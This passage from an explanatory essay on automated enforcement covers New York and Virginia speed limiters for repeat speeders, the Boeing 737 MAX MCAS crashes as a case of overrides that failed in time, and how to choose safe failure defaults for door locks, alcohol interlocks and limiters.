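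New York lawmakers also disagreed about the allowance. In May, *NYC 'super speeders' bill heads into final state budget* (Flaks, 2026) reported that they were still negotiating how many times a driver could override the limiter in an emergency. The original bill would have let a judge set the number, and the judge could have considered whether a driver cares for a sick parent or lives far from a hospital.

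New York State lawmakers passed a law that lets New York City require a speed limiter for a car with at least 16 school-zone speed camera violations in 12 months. Streetsblog NYC's *State Lawmakers Pass Gov. Hochul's Stop Super Speeders Proposal* (2026) explains that the city must first send a notice, and that owners who don't install the device may lose their registration. Families for Safe Streets expects the law to cover about 10,000 drivers a year and says it is the only such law that relies on camera tickets.

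Cameras identify the car and not the driver, so their tickets would be weak evidence for suspending somebody's licence. They are better evidence for fitting a speed limiter, which restrains the car that the cameras recorded. But a limiter restrains everyone who drives that car, including careful drivers who borrow it.

These programmes involve a decision to fit the limiter and then many decisions about the car's speed. The decision to fit it can wait for a person, because taking two more weeks to examine a year of violations does little harm. The limiter then has to act alone, since no reviewer could approve every press of the accelerator. In Virginia, judges consider the driver's record once and let the limiter control the car's speed after that. If every new car had an alcohol lock, nobody would make such a decision about the individual driver, which is a good reason to require the lock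 to be more accurate or easier to override.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

People can't always use an override in time. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a flight-control program called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS didn't enforce a law, but it resembled a preventive lock because it acted against the pilots' commands and left them to correct it. It relied on only one of the plane's two sensors at a time.

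On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor was faulty, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots could raise the nose with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after each correction. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The pilots could also override MCAS with a pair of switches that cut power to the motor it was using. A different crew had used them on the same plane the previous evening and landed safely, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The crew of Flight 610 did not use them. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew had to work out what was wrong from a confusing set of warnings while MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

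In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did cut the power. They then had to adjust the tail by hand with a wheel, but the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. They apparently switched the power back on to use the motor. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

The EDPS cites the 737 MAX to warn against assuming that people and machines will naturally compensate for each other's weaknesses. It says the pilots struggled to override the software because of limited transparency and poor training. Better training would probably have helped, but the Ethiopian crew found the right switches and still couldn't recover. In the model's terms, q was close to zero in the seconds when the crew needed to regain control, even though they had two ways to override the software.

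Boeing later redesigned MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time they detect the problem, and can't push harder than the pilots can pull back. These changes limit the damage from a false trigger even if the pilots are slow to understand it.

Enforcement systems can use the same precautions. Before a limiter slows a car sharply, it could compare the car's satellite position with a camera's reading of the road signs. If an attendant opens a locked door, it should stay open until someone deliberately resets it, even if the camera still doesn't recognise the person. Designers should also test an override with ordinary users under time pressure, because an engineer who knows what has gone wrong will find the right button much faster.

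### When the power fails or nobody answers

Every enforcement system needs a default, the state it enters when the power, the connection or the reviewer fails. The best default depends on which mistake is worse and how common breaches are. Let b again be the base rate of breaches, W the harm from wrongly blocking someone, and H the harm from letting a breach through. Without a working sensor, the system can't tell cases apart, so blocking everyone causes an average harm of (1 − b)W per case, and letting everyone through causes bH. Blocking is better only if H / W is greater than (1 − b) / b.

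Suppose one in ten of a convicted drunk driver's attempts to start a car involves alcohol. If the car's alcohol sensor breaks, preventing the car from starting is better only if a drunk journey does more than nine times as much harm as a needless lockout. For the general public, where roughly one trip in 1,800 involves an impaired driver, the journey would have to be about 1,800 times as harmful. It could therefore be reasonable to keep a convicted driver's car off when the sensor breaks but let everyone else's start.

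Fire rules for doors are stricter because a locked exit can kill many people at once. Locksmiths call an electronic lock "fail-safe" if it opens without power and "fail-secure" if it stays locked. American model building codes generally require electromagnetic locks on exit doors to release when the power fails or the fire alarm goes off. But the street side of an office door can stay locked to keep burglars out during a power cut, as long as a handle always lets staff open the door from inside.

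The codes also allow a delayed exit in some buildings, such as shops. When somebody pushes on the door, an alarm sounds and the door normally opens within 15 seconds. The delay gives staff a chance to catch a thief or stop someone from wandering into danger, but the door opens without anyone's approval, even if no staff are there. If the fire alarm sounds, the delay ends at once, because even 15 seconds may be too long in a fire.

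Alcohol interlocks have a safe default once the car is moving. They require further breath tests during the journey, but if the driver fails or misses one, the engine keeps running. The device records the event and may sound the horn or flash the lights until the driver stops. Some interlocks also allow an emergency start without a breath test and record that it happened. This lets a driver escape a wildfire and explain later, but a drunk driver with no emergency could also use it.

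Speed limiters are harder because the driver may cause the failure. EU cars must show a warning light if speed assistance stops working, and a separate signal if the system can't find the speed limit. This is enough for a device that drivers are allowed to switch off. But a repeat speeder who knows that losing the satellite signal lifts the limit has a reason to block the antenna. The *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program (ISAP) Client Portal* from VASAP, the agency that runs Virginia's programme, lists other gaps. The limiter doesn't enforce changing limits near schools and roadworks, and the driver has to slow down when the limit drops.

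A limiter that loses its signal could fall back to the highest speed limit in the state. The driver could then keep up with traffic on any road, but the car still couldn't reach the 100 mph that led to the court order. Removing all limits would reward tampering, and keeping the last known limit would be dangerous, since a car that lost its signal on a 25 mph street could then enter a highway at 25 mph.
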